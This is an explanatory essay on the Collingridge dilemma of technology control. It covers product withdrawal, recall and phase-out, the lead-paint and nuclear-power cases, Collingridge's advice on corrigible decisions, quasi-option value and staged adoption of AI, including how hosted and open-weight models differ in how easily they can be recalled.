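# Reversibility, product recall and the Collingridge dilemma for new technologies

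## The dilemma of control and the ways a product can be taken back

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, is the claim that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, and hardest to control once the harm is plain. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It has since become a common starting point in technology assessment, the field that tries to predict the social effects of new technologies early enough to influence them. The problem arises for medicines, cars, building materials and AI models, and much of the evidence on it comes from attempts to take a product back.

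Collingridge wrote that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers on innovation policy cite this passage far more often than they engage with the argument around it. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Croy (1996) returns to the two conditions from which the argument starts. To avoid the bad effects of a technology, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology so that the effects do not occur. Collingridge argued that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. His example was the car. In 1908 its design or use would have been easy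 to change, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time he wrote, those effects were obvious and the car was very hard to change.

Collingridge thought that people deciding about a new technology act in ignorance, which is worse than ordinary uncertainty. They cannot list all the possible outcomes, give each a probability and pick the action with the best average result, as someone deciding under risk can. Nobody in 1908 could have given a probability to lead pollution from petrol, because nobody had identified it as a possible outcome. Croy thinks that this overstates the case because prediction comes in degrees. Someone judging the electric car in 1990 could forecast its consequences much better than anyone could forecast those of the 1908 car. That seems right, and it means that the first half of the dilemma depends on how much people already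 understand about the particular product.

People lose the power to change a technology as other products, habits and interests grow up around it, because changing it then means changing them too. Collingridge called this process entrenchment. Genus and Stirling stress that people who want to alter a mature technology may lack the means even when its effects are clear, partly because the firms and experts invested in it can shield it from criticism.

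A third assumption, about time, connects the assumptions about knowledge and power. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) lists all three and questions whether they hold for present-day research and industry. The dilemma arises only if people learn about harm after they have lost the power to act on it. If they notice harm sooner, or if a product stays easy to remove for longer, there is a period in which they know enough to act and still can.

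### Products that nobody can explain

An engineer with a theory of how a bridge carries load can work out, before anyone crosses it, what weight would make it collapse. The theory meets the first of Collingridge's conditions in advance. An unexplained technology, one that works reliably enough for people to use although nobody can say how it works, has no such theory. Its makers can still test it, and a good trial may establish that harm is rare among participants. It is much harder to predict the effects for a group, a dose or a length of use that the trial left out, because nobody knows which differences matter. Croy allows that a long history of trial and error can partly substitute for a theory, but a new product lacks that history.

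Safety then depends on noticing harm and stopping it. This can work without any explanation: doctors linked thalidomide, a sedative, to birth defects long before anyone understood how it caused them. What it costs is easiest to see in a simple sum, for a product that does harm at a steady rate:

harm done = harm per day × (days until someone notices + days until use stops)

Suppose a product injures ten people a day, nobody notices for 200 days, and removing it from use takes another 100. It will injure 3,000 people, 2,000 of them before anyone has a reason to act. Even a perfect recall could prevent only the last 1,000 injuries. If sales are growing, the delay in noticing also makes the recall larger, because there are more copies to find. Reversibility therefore matters most when harm is hardest to foresee, but even then it can prevent only part of that harm.

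### Withdrawal, recall and phase-out

Withdrawal ends the sale or supply of a product. A recall retrieves, repairs or disables the copies that users already have. A phase-out is the planned replacement of a whole class of products over years.

The legal meanings of "recall" and "withdrawal" differ confusingly between the European Union and the United States. In the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers consumer goods but not medicines or food, a withdrawal keeps a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims to get back a product that a consumer already has. The American rules for food, drugs and medical devices are in the eCFR's *Title 21*, part of the US government's online edition of its federal regulations. They define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product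 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers unlawful. A correction can leave the product where it is, and includes repair, relabelling, destruction on the spot and monitoring patients. "Market withdrawal" in these rules means a removal or correction over a minor violation or none at all, such as routine stock rotation. An American firm that pulls an unlawful and dangerous drug from pharmacies is therefore carrying out a recall rather than a market withdrawal.

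The EU defines recall more broadly for AI than for consumer goods. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, the recall of an AI system includes returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A user can return software and still keep a copy, so the last two measures matter more in practice.

Phase-outs belong mostly to environmental law. InforMEA's *Phasing out*, an entry on a website about environmental treaties, describes the aim as avoiding, as far as possible, the sale or use of a product that poses a risk to people or the environment, ideally by replacing it with a less hazardous one. The best-known case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer. Its member countries must end their production and consumption of these substances on fixed schedules. UNEP, the United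 Nations Environment Programme, defines consumption here as production plus imports minus exports, so it measures only new supply. The treaty's definitions, in UNEP's *Article 1*, also exclude any controlled substance that is already inside a manufactured product. This kind of phase-out therefore involves no recall, and a country could bring its consumption to zero while old refrigerators containing the same substances kept running.

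### Four meanings of "reversible"

When people call a product reversible they may have any of four things in mind:

1. Its supply can stop.
2. Someone can retrieve or disable the copies already in use.
3. Its users can manage without it.
4. The damage it has done can be undone.

A maker or a regulator can usually stop the supply of a product, but retrieving copies already supplied requires the cooperation of whoever has them. Whether people can manage without the product depends on what else is available, and the damage it has done may be impossible to undo.

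Lead paint in American homes shows that a product can be reversible in some of the four ways but not in others. Supply stopped when the United States banned lead-based paint for residential use in 1978. Users could manage without it because decorators had lead-free paint for the same walls. On those two points alone, lead paint looks easy to reverse.

The old paint, however, stayed where it was. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *I thought lead-based paint had been phased out* cites a federal housing survey which estimated that 38 million occupied homes, or 40% of all housing units, still contained some of it. Florida Realtors' *EPA Adopts Stronger Lead Paint Exposure Standards* (2024), a news item from an estate agents' trade body, gave an estimate of 31 million homes in October 2024, 46 years after the ban, including 3.8 million with children living in them. CDC's *About Lead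 in Paint* puts the number of homes with an actual hazard, such as peeling paint or contaminated dust, at about 29 million. These counts measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of decline. The paint remains because it is bonded to windowsills, doors and stairs in separate buildings with separate owners, and no manufacturer can recall it. Regulators have been left to manage it in place. The EPA's 2024 rule tightened the standards for finding and cleaning up lead dust, and the agency expected it to reduce the exposure of up to 1.2 million people a year.

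Lead harms the developing brain, and the harm can last. Stripping lead paint from a windowsill protects the next child who lives in the house, but it doesn't undo the harm to a previous child who swallowed the dust. The FDA's recall classes also take into account whether harm can be reversed. In the eCFR, Class II covers products that may cause "temporary or medically reversible" harm, or whose chance of causing serious harm is remote, while Class I covers those with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Even if a Class I recall recovered every unit sold, the injuries already caused could remain.

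Lead paint also illustrates the knowledge side of the dilemma. Genus and Stirling mention what Collingridge's readers know as the "Kehoe" problem. Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure. People can be slow to notice harm because the evidence is slow to appear, and also because one expert dominates the field responsible for detecting it.

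### Model weights, hosted models and open-weight models

With an AI model, the second meaning of "reversible" depends on how the developer supplies it. The core of a modern model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The AI Act calls such numbers "learnable parameters". They are set by training rather than by hand. A computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the one wanted, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The trained model can work well even though nobody, including its developers, can read the numbers and say in general why it answers as it does. Researchers have explained parts of the behaviour of some models, but for most practical purposes a large model is an unexplained technology.

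A model's weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a contracted cloud company controls. Users send text over a network and receive a reply, but the weights never leave the servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, and anyone may download, copy and run them.

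The developer of a hosted model can therefore stop supply and retrieve copies in a single act, because switching off the service leaves users with nothing to run. American law has a separate name, stock recovery, for taking back goods that never left a firm's direct control. Switching off a hosted model is about as simple physically, but the large difference is that people are already using it. An open-weight model is closer to the paint. The developer can end its own supply by deleting the files from its site, but the copies on other people's machines keep working, and someone would have to find and reach each one to disable it.

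Where a model's weights are stored does not determine how disruptive a shutdown would be or whether it would undo harm already done. A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around a hosted model may find it very hard to cope without it. If someone has used the model to commit fraud, shutting it down does not return the victim's money.

### Three answers and the facts that divide them

Collingridge's answer was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. Others would hold a technology back while its harms are unknown. European product law partly reflects this view, since the European Union requires that its safety regulation be applied with "due account of the precautionary principle", the idea that authorities may act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The third answer is to release early, watch what happens and correct mistakes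 as they appear. European law also includes a version of this approach, which the European Commission lists as post-market monitoring, in which providers of AI systems collect and review experience from use to spot any need for corrective action.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, distrusts the search for an answer to the dilemma. In *A forensics of wishing*, he argues that treating the dilemma as a problem to be solved means treating the future as something people can design. This objection counts more against promises to steer a technology to a chosen end than against rules for acting when nobody can foresee the end. All three answers can take the form of these more modest rules.

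Their supporters disagree partly about values, chiefly how much benefit it is right to give up to prevent an injury. They also disagree a good deal about facts, including whether and how people notice harm in time. Holding back makes most sense if knowledge of the harms grows over time without wider use (learning by waiting), for instance through laboratory work or slow effects in the few people already exposed. If the harms come to light only when many people have the product (learning by use), a delay postpones both the benefits and the discovery of the harms.

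Whether a product can safely be released early depends on whether anyone can take it back and whether society can still do without it when problems emerge. A developer who can disable every copy within a day can reasonably take risks that would be reckless for a maker of house paint. But a government with the power to order a shutdown may not dare to use it once hospitals or payment systems rely on the product. Choosing correctable technologies is an attempt to secure both conditions in advance, and it assumes that someone can tell at the start which technologies will stay correctable. How easily an AI model can be withdrawn may well depend on whether it is hosted or open-weight, and on whether people use it as a convenience or have built their work around it.

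## Collingridge's advice to choose technologies whose mistakes can be corrected

Collingridge accepted that people will fail to foresee much of the harm a new technology does, so he did not expect better forecasting to solve his dilemma. He advised people to keep the power to change the technology until the harm shows. Some readers know only the dilemma, although he spent much of his career working out this advice.

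The advice rests on fallibilism, the view that any belief or decision may turn out to be wrong, however good the reasons for it. Collingridge took this from Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who held that no amount of evidence can prove a theory. Popper thought science advances because researchers propose testable theories and then try to refute them. Collingridge wanted people to treat decisions about technology the same way. Genus and Stirling explain that he opposed what he called the justificationist model, in which a decision counts as rational only if the people making it can fully justify it beforehand. That standard gives officials and experts a strong incentive to play down what they do not know.

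Someone who can put a probability on every outcome may come close to meeting that standard. Nobody can do so under ignorance, because any weighing of the outcomes leaves out those that nobody has thought of, however terrible. Collingridge concluded that people in this position should instead compare their options by how soon anyone would find out that a choice was wrong and how much it would cost to correct.

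### What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people would discover a mistake early and cheaply, the damage would be small, and they could undo it "quickly and at little expense". For example, a city could serve a new suburb by leasing buses or building a tram line, but nobody knows how many people will move there. If few do, the city can send the buses elsewhere within weeks, whereas tram rails would stay in the road and the city would have to keep repaying the loan for them.

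Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost, which in this example is low for the buses and high for the tram. When nobody can estimate control costs in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. The term is ambiguous, because in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge also uses it for the cost of making something controllable in the first place. The city pays this second kind of cost if carrying each passenger by bus costs more than it would on a busy tram.

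Flexibility means keeping future options open. A city that starts with buses can still build a tram later, but if it builds the tram first, it may have no money left for anything else. Collingridge regarded making corrigible decisions, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping options open as the same skill.

A choice is insensitive to error when people can find and remedy a mistake quickly and the costs of the mistake "make little difference to the final pay-off". If two models of bus cost about the same to run, choosing the worse one hardly matters, so a city doesn't need to spend a year studying them.

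Genus and Stirling also distinguish corrigibility from controllability, which is society's ability to change a technology's direction as well as fix its faults. A tram company can easily repair a faulty door, but residents who want the line rerouted have much less chance of success.

These criteria all depend on monitoring, which Collingridge defined as the "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". He wanted monitoring to continue for as long as debate remained possible, even for technologies that were already entrenched. The criteria are attractive for an unexplained technology because people can apply them without knowing how a product works, provided that someone can recognise a bad result when it appears.

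### What takes control away

Collingridge described several causes of lost control, of which entrenchment is the best known. Another is competition between firms, countries or regional blocs. When rivals all assume that the same technology will dominate, they race to improve it and stop exploring alternatives.

Expert dogmatism flourishes where scrutiny is weak or not independent. Experts tend to work for the large organisations that can pay them, so critics have fewer experts on their side. Secrecy rules can also hide important facts. Collingridge saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, and wanted institutions that expected them to disagree and let each side examine the other's case.

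In his last book on technology, *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge looked for four signs of an inflexible technology: a long lead time between decision and first use, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A long lead time delays the first evidence of a mistake. It is hard to cancel only part of a large unit, because half a unit is usually useless. High capital costs mean most of the money is spent before the product has proved itself, and special infrastructure may have no other use. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, the American space shuttle, large irrigation schemes in developing countries, and tower blocks assembled from factory-made parts. Each was expected to bring savings through its size, but a wrong decision would be slow and expensive to correct.

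### The hedging circle

Collingridge's account of electricity supply shows how careful planners can lock themselves into a technology. They do not know how much electricity people will want in ten years, so they assume high growth to be safe. They rely mainly on large power stations, which take many years to build. They therefore compare the mistake of building too much with the mistake of building too little.

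Suppose that electricity demand may rise by a tenth, and that the power stations needed to meet the rise would take ten years to build and cost £20 billion. If planners build them and demand stays flat, they waste the £20 billion. If they don't build and demand rises, the shortage costs the country £5 billion a year, or £50 billion over the ten years it takes to catch up. Building looks like the cheaper mistake, so they build. The stations open with power to spare, suppliers promote electric heating to sell it, and households buy heaters. Demand rises to meet supply, so the forecast appears to have been right and the next planners make the same generous assumption, a cycle Collingridge called the hedging circle.

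The figures are invented, but they show how planners can escape a circular argument. If the country could add small generators or insulate homes within two years, a shortage would cost £10 billion rather than £50 billion, and waiting would be the cheaper mistake. Much of the danger of building too little comes from the planners' existing reliance on a technology that is slow to build, and they then treat that danger as a reason to order more of it.

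British experience gives more support to this account's claim about high forecasts than to its claim that demand grows to fill the expected supply. An analysis in New Energy World, an energy magazine, compared more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2002 to 2009 with what happened. Energy demand fell to a level that only one of them had considered plausible, partly because homes, industry and services became more efficient. That is good evidence that forecasts can lean heavily towards high demand. The fall also shows that demand does not always grow to fill the expected supply, so the circle is a tendency that efficiency can overcome. New Power's *Beware a fixed approach to flexibility* argues that energy systems designed around present habits help to perpetuate them. This is close to Collingridge's reasoning, but it is an argument rather than a measurement.

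### A nuclear station compared with smaller units

Collingridge's main example of an inflexible technology was nuclear power, the subject of a book he published in 1983. He examined its history in Britain, the United States and France, and concluded that inflexible technologies were not worth developing. He considered the breeder reactor, which produces new fuel as it runs, even more inflexible.

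Suppose one country orders a nuclear station and another orders a hundred small generators with the same total output. When each project is a third complete, both countries discover that they need only a third of the power. The second country can cancel the remaining generators and use the ones it has. The first has an unfinished station that produces nothing, and must either complete it or write off the money.

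The record of nuclear construction mostly fits this picture. Project Production Institute's *Lean Methods in Nuclear Power* reports an analysis of more than 1,000 infrastructure projects in which nuclear stations cost on average 120% more than planned and took 65% longer than scheduled. The analyst blamed large, complex projects with unique designs, which take so long that teams have few chances to apply lessons from one to the next. According to New Power's *Nuclear* (2018), most other technologies can go through several generations while the nuclear industry prepares a single unit. The same article welcomed a proposal by Britain's National Infrastructure Commission to build nuclear plants one at a time instead of committing to a series. A series might be cheaper per plant, but building one at a time lets the country stop after any of them.

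Lead time depends on regulators, suppliers and skills as well as on the size of the machine, so a technology that is flexible when a country chooses it may not stay flexible. Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped* reports that Hinkley Point C, a nuclear station under construction in south-west England, will have taken at least 13 years to build and gone £17 billion over budget. Before 1965, Britain approved nuclear stations in months and regularly built them in under five years. Smaller machines can also be slow to arrive. The energy blog Watt-Logic puts the current lead time for a new gas turbine at seven to eight years, because supply chains have lengthened.

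### Whether corrigibility is worth its price

Croy mainly objects that the advice depends on the forecasts that Collingridge rules out. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer cannot spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors. To decide how much to spend, the developer needs a rough estimate of what the errors will cost. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody foresaw the problem or had the means to measure it. The costs are therefore hardest to estimate in the early years, when Collingridge most wanted people to choose the corrigible path.

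Collingridge gave a partial answer in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. A city can tell that rails are harder to move than buses without forecasting passenger numbers. Croy replies that this doesn't tell the city whether flexibility is worth paying for, since mistakes may be rare or trivial. He is right, and the gas turbines raise another problem for Collingridge because their lead time changed with conditions outside the machine. People can often use Collingridge's criteria to rank options by how easy they are to reverse, but not to decide how much to spend on reversibility.

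Croy also doubts that anyone can maximise the number of open options, because every decision closes some and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. People want more *useful* options, and recognising those takes at least some ability to predict. This is a fair criticism of the slogan about keeping options open, but a weaker one of the narrower advice to avoid commitments that are expensive to undo.

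Urgency is a more serious problem. In one of Croy's examples, someone looking for a cure for AIDS may reasonably accept a less flexible approach if it promises to be faster. Genus and Stirling see the same difficulty in climate change, which seems to demand rapid and very broad changes. They suggest that many small steps can add up to a radical change, but admit that the tension remains. It seems unavoidable, since a country that needs to replace its power stations within 20 years cannot wait for each experiment to finish before starting the next.

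Liebert and Schmidt go further in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. They suggest that if people took his criteria seriously, nobody might develop new technologies at all. Almost any important technology will become expensive to remove, so this follows if people use the criteria to veto technologies, but not if they use them to choose between technologies that serve the same purpose, as the city did with its buses and tram.

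Croy's proposal is milder than Collingridge's and easier to defend. People in complete ignorance have no reason to prefer any path, and might as well choose at random. When they know a little, they should develop several alternatives and make sure that some can be corrected. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the best. *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* takes a similar view of power generation and defends diversification as better than relying on probabilities. It also warns that, without an agreed definition of "diversity", anyone with a favourite technology can claim that the mix needs it.

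### Who does the correcting

Several critics think that Collingridge pictured technology as a machine and society as an operator outside it. Genus and Stirling trace this objection to Johnston in 1984 and to Kiran, who wrote in 2012 about telecare, the remote monitoring of patients at home. Kiran thinks that technical and social questions develop together, so that people work out what a device is for while they are designing and adopting it. A simple choice between acting early and late misses this stage in between. Collingridge replied to Johnston in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". His work on experts and large organisations supports this reply, although the word "control" does suggest an outside operator.

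Liebert and Schmidt also examine the dilemma's three assumptions, which concern time, knowledge and power. They think Collingridge relied on an old picture in which basic research leads to a product, which reaches the market before politicians intervene from outside. He was also vague about what counts as "early" and "late". In their view, much research today has practical goals from the start, so people can discuss those goals while a research programme is still taking shape. Society can therefore influence a technology earlier, but only its intended effects. For example, a discussion in 1908 about what cars were for would not have revealed the trouble with leaded petrol.

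Neither reply settles who should have the power to correct a mistake. Collingridge drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small policy changes and continual bargaining between the groups they affect. Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", and he thought societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling object that he never explains how to identify the affected groups in advance, or how weak groups could hold their own against strong ones. Giving each group a veto also allows any one of them to block the removal of a risky project.

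Power may also explain why governments choose inflexible technologies. Large, centralised nuclear programmes suited states that wanted central control and gave experts and administrators a continuing role. If so, pointing out the inflexibility would not have changed many minds, because some decision-makers wanted the features that caused it.

### Risks that governments have managed well and badly

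The legal scholar Edward Parson thinks that the dilemma is real but much less severe than its strongest versions imply. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) he argues that regulation often lags behind a technology and then catches up. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Campaigners usually fail in their first attempt or two, but as a product spreads, its damage becomes harder to deny, and better control methods make it cheaper to act. Parson adds that this counts as success only if the environment can recover from the delay.

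He groups past risks by whether people knew enough about them and whether they had the means to control them. Three kinds have gone comparatively well and three badly.

| Kind of risk | Examples | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| *Managed well* | | |
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Pollutants from combustion | Regulators could measure the pollutants and already had tools to limit them |
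| Complex systems with precaution built in | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Few sites or standard designs, backup safety systems, wide agreement on strict control |
| Extreme risks from scientific research | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Public funders had leverage, and a small community of researchers could debate the risk |
| *Managed badly* | | |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, acid rain, CFCs | Honest scientific doubt became mixed with resistance from industry |
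| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children | Uses were hard to predict, and control had to reach individual behaviour |
| Weakly defined technologies | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology | One name covered very different activities, so rules could miss their target |

Nuclear power's good safety record is surprising, because Collingridge regarded the technology as the clearest case of his dilemma. Parson cites estimates that the Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Parson attributes nuclear power's record to backup safety systems, competent operators and general acceptance of strict rules.

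This shows that a technology can be very hard to reverse and still fairly safe to run, provided that its builders take enough precautions at the start. It doesn't refute Collingridge, who worried at least as much about the cost of a mistaken commitment as about accidents. Hinkley Point C illustrates that cost well. Parson cautions that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst failures are rare, and notes that the United States still has no sound solution for its most dangerous nuclear waste.

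In 2016, before today's large models, Parson placed AI among the weakly defined technologies, and the description still fits. The term covers spam filters, medical imaging software and general-purpose chatbots, which pose very different risks. Large models also belong with the technologies whose harm depends on how people respond to them, since one person may use a model to draft letters and another to commit fraud.

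Newly discovered ways of causing harm also matter. A novel engine still burns fuel, so chemists can list most of what will come out of its exhaust. Nobody has a comparable list of effects for an AI model whose workings nobody can explain. Some of AI's effects are familiar, though, such as data centres' electricity use, and Parson's argument gives reason to expect regulation to catch up with those.

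Like nuclear power and aviation, hosted models run in a limited number of places under organisations that a regulator can identify, which makes monitoring practical. But Parson notes that operators learn most from stable or standardised systems, and that each major innovation once again makes the risks harder to assess. AI developers replace their models often, and governments have not reached the broad agreement on strict control that exists for reactors and airliners.

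How an institution uses AI also affects how easily it can correct a mistake. Croy considered this in 1996 when he compared educational programs that make teaching decisions with ones that advise a teacher. He favoured developing advisory programs just as vigorously, because they leave in charge a human teacher who can adapt to unexpected situations. One of his examples was a program that eventually replaced graduate assistants in marking students' work. A university that finds a fault in such a program needs someone else who can do the marking, but if it had kept its assistants and used the program to advise them, it could stop taking the advice.

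Parson thinks governments have only two broad choices for capabilities that anyone can obtain. They can intervene earlier, while researchers are still developing the capability, or let it spread and hope for the best. He was thinking of gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200, but open-weight models raise the same difficulty. He prefers to intervene, even if this means restricting some research before anyone has established the danger. Since such rules would rest on weak evidence, he wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn more. This applies Collingridge's test of corrigibility to the regulation as well as to the technology. Giving regulators this flexibility would move some power from elected bodies to technical agencies, and Parson accepts that this raises serious questions about accountability.

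## The case for holding back while harms are unknown

People who would restrict risky research early, as Parson would, usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that threatens harm. *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late* (2026), an opinion article in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, says the statement should cover AI development.

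Even a leading critic of the precautionary principle, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, finds its weak versions sensible. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he accepts that governments may have good reason to regulate a carcinogen before anyone has proved that low doses cause illness. But the Rio wording doesn't specify how long a government should hold a technology back or how much benefit it should give up. The Wingspread wording, taken literally, could keep out almost any new product, because nobody can prove the absence of an unknown harm. Economists have a more precise argument for waiting, which doesn't require giving the worst case extra weight and shows when waiting stops being worthwhile.

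### Why waiting has a value of its own

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when building on it would destroy it for good. Leaving it alone would keep both choices open while people learned more about the consequences of building. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

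A simple cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain amount with its average and picks the option with the highest total. Henry showed that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even when the person deciding cares only about the average result and is not averse to risk. For example, someone considering a road through a forest can wait for new information and build only if the news is good, but once the road is built, the same information comes too late to change the decision. Economists call this extra reason for waiting the irreversibility effect.

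Quasi-option value is the amount that the averages leave out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, defines it as the value of the information that a government gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate it as a difference:

quasi-option value = value of waiting if the new information will guide the next decision − value of waiting if it will not

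The name comes from finance, where an option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something later without having to do so. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that is too expensive to mine today. The investor is paying partly for the chance to mine it if costs fall. A government that holds a technology back gives up benefits now for the chance to refuse it later if it turns out to be harmful.

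Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to clear up a confusion about quasi-option value, which is never negative but may be too small to outweigh the benefits of going ahead. Arrow and Fisher thought irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against its costs in the usual way. They never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

### A two-period illustration

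The figures in this example are invented. A company wants to release a new technology. There is an 80% chance that it is benign and would bring a gain of 10 in each of two periods, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and would cause a loss of 30 in each. At the end of period one everyone learns which it is, whether or not the company has released it. If the company releases it permanently, the average result is:

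permanent release = 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30) = 4

If the company waits, it gains nothing in period one. In period two it releases the technology only if it is benign:

waiting = 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is therefore worth 8, twice as much as permanent release, which is worth 4. Someone who forgot that the truth would come out would value waiting at only 2, the average result of one period of release at today's odds, and would release the technology at once. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 8 − 2 = 6. It equals the average harm that the company avoids in period two by knowing the truth, 0.2 × 30.

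Suppose now that the company can recall the technology. The recovered share, r, is the fraction of continuing harm that a recall stops. It is 0 if a recall achieves nothing and 1 if it stops all the harm from period two onwards. Harm in period one has already happened, so no recall affects it. Release is now worth:

release with recall = (8 − 6) + (8 − 6 × (1 − r)) = 4 + 6r

Release is worth more than waiting, which is worth 8, only if r, the share of continuing harm the company expects to stop, is greater than two thirds. A company that expects to stop half the harm should wait, because release would be worth 7. If it expects to stop 90%, release is worth 9.4 and it should go ahead. For lead paint, r was close to zero because nobody could retrieve the paint from people's walls. For other products, r depends on how well recalls work in practice.

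The two-thirds threshold belongs to these particular figures and should not be applied to real products. It moves quickly as the size of the possible loss changes:

| Loss per period if harmful | Permanent release | Release with a perfect recall | Waiting | Recovered share needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 13 | 8 | None |
| 30 | 4 | 10 | 8 | More than two thirds |
| 50 | −4 | 6 | 8 | No share is enough |

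When the possible loss is small, the company should release the technology even if it can never recall it. When the loss is very large, the company should hold back even if a recall would work perfectly, because a single period of harm is too much to risk. With the other figures unchanged, the quality of the recall affects the decision only for losses between 20 and 40.

The example also assumes that a recall causes no losses of its own. If withdrawing a harmful technology disrupted its users and caused a loss of 5, release would lose another 1 on average and the threshold would rise to five sixths. A society that depends heavily on a product therefore needs a better recall to justify releasing it early.

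The OECD points out that quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If the company learned nothing during period one, waiting would be worth 2 and permanent release would still be worth 4. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning without development was common in environmental decisions. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants while the forest stands, whereas an oil company has to drill to find out whether a site holds oil.

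The original proofs also dealt with simple choices, such as building the whole road or none of it. It is less clear that the effect holds when someone can choose any amount of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less consumption at one time in return for more at another. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) link this line of work to the precautionary principle, which they treat as a response to risks that people are still learning about. On that reading, precaution is a temporary policy, to be tightened or relaxed as new information arrives.

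### Slow adoption across an economy

Choosing only between releasing and withholding a technology is too crude when it spreads through an economy over decades. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will. If a disaster happens, each sector using the new technology suffers damage unless it can switch back.

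Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best policy is therefore to let the sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first and to add the others as confidence grows. In words, a sector should adopt when:

extra output per year > yearly chance of a disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × cost of being stuck

The losses from being stuck with a new technology include the continuing damage and the output the old technology would have produced. In the numerical example in their working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume an initial 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, an expected wait of 20 years if one is coming, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The yearly chance of a disaster therefore starts at 1%, and after 20 years without one, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%. If the new technology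 grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adopting a better technology more slowly makes sense in this model because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, because more of the benefit lies far in the future. The result depends on damage being large and rising in step with productivity. This is plausible for automated cyberattacks, but less so for harms that have little to do with a system's capability.

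The slow timetable also depends on how easily sectors can switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each sector has a 50% chance of being unable to do so. If that chance were zero, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero too, and every sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. The 50% figure is assumed for the example rather than estimated from past technologies. To make it plausible, they suggest that language models in secondary schools may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning, which could well be true but cannot be shown with the model.

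The model assumes that a sector that can switch back does so as soon as disaster strikes and suffers no lasting damage. This understates the risk of adopting early, because real users may suffer for months or years before anyone notices. That delay is a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They do so mainly for simplicity, though they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is everywhere. The economist Joshua Gans has since extended their model so that people learn only where someone adopts the technology.

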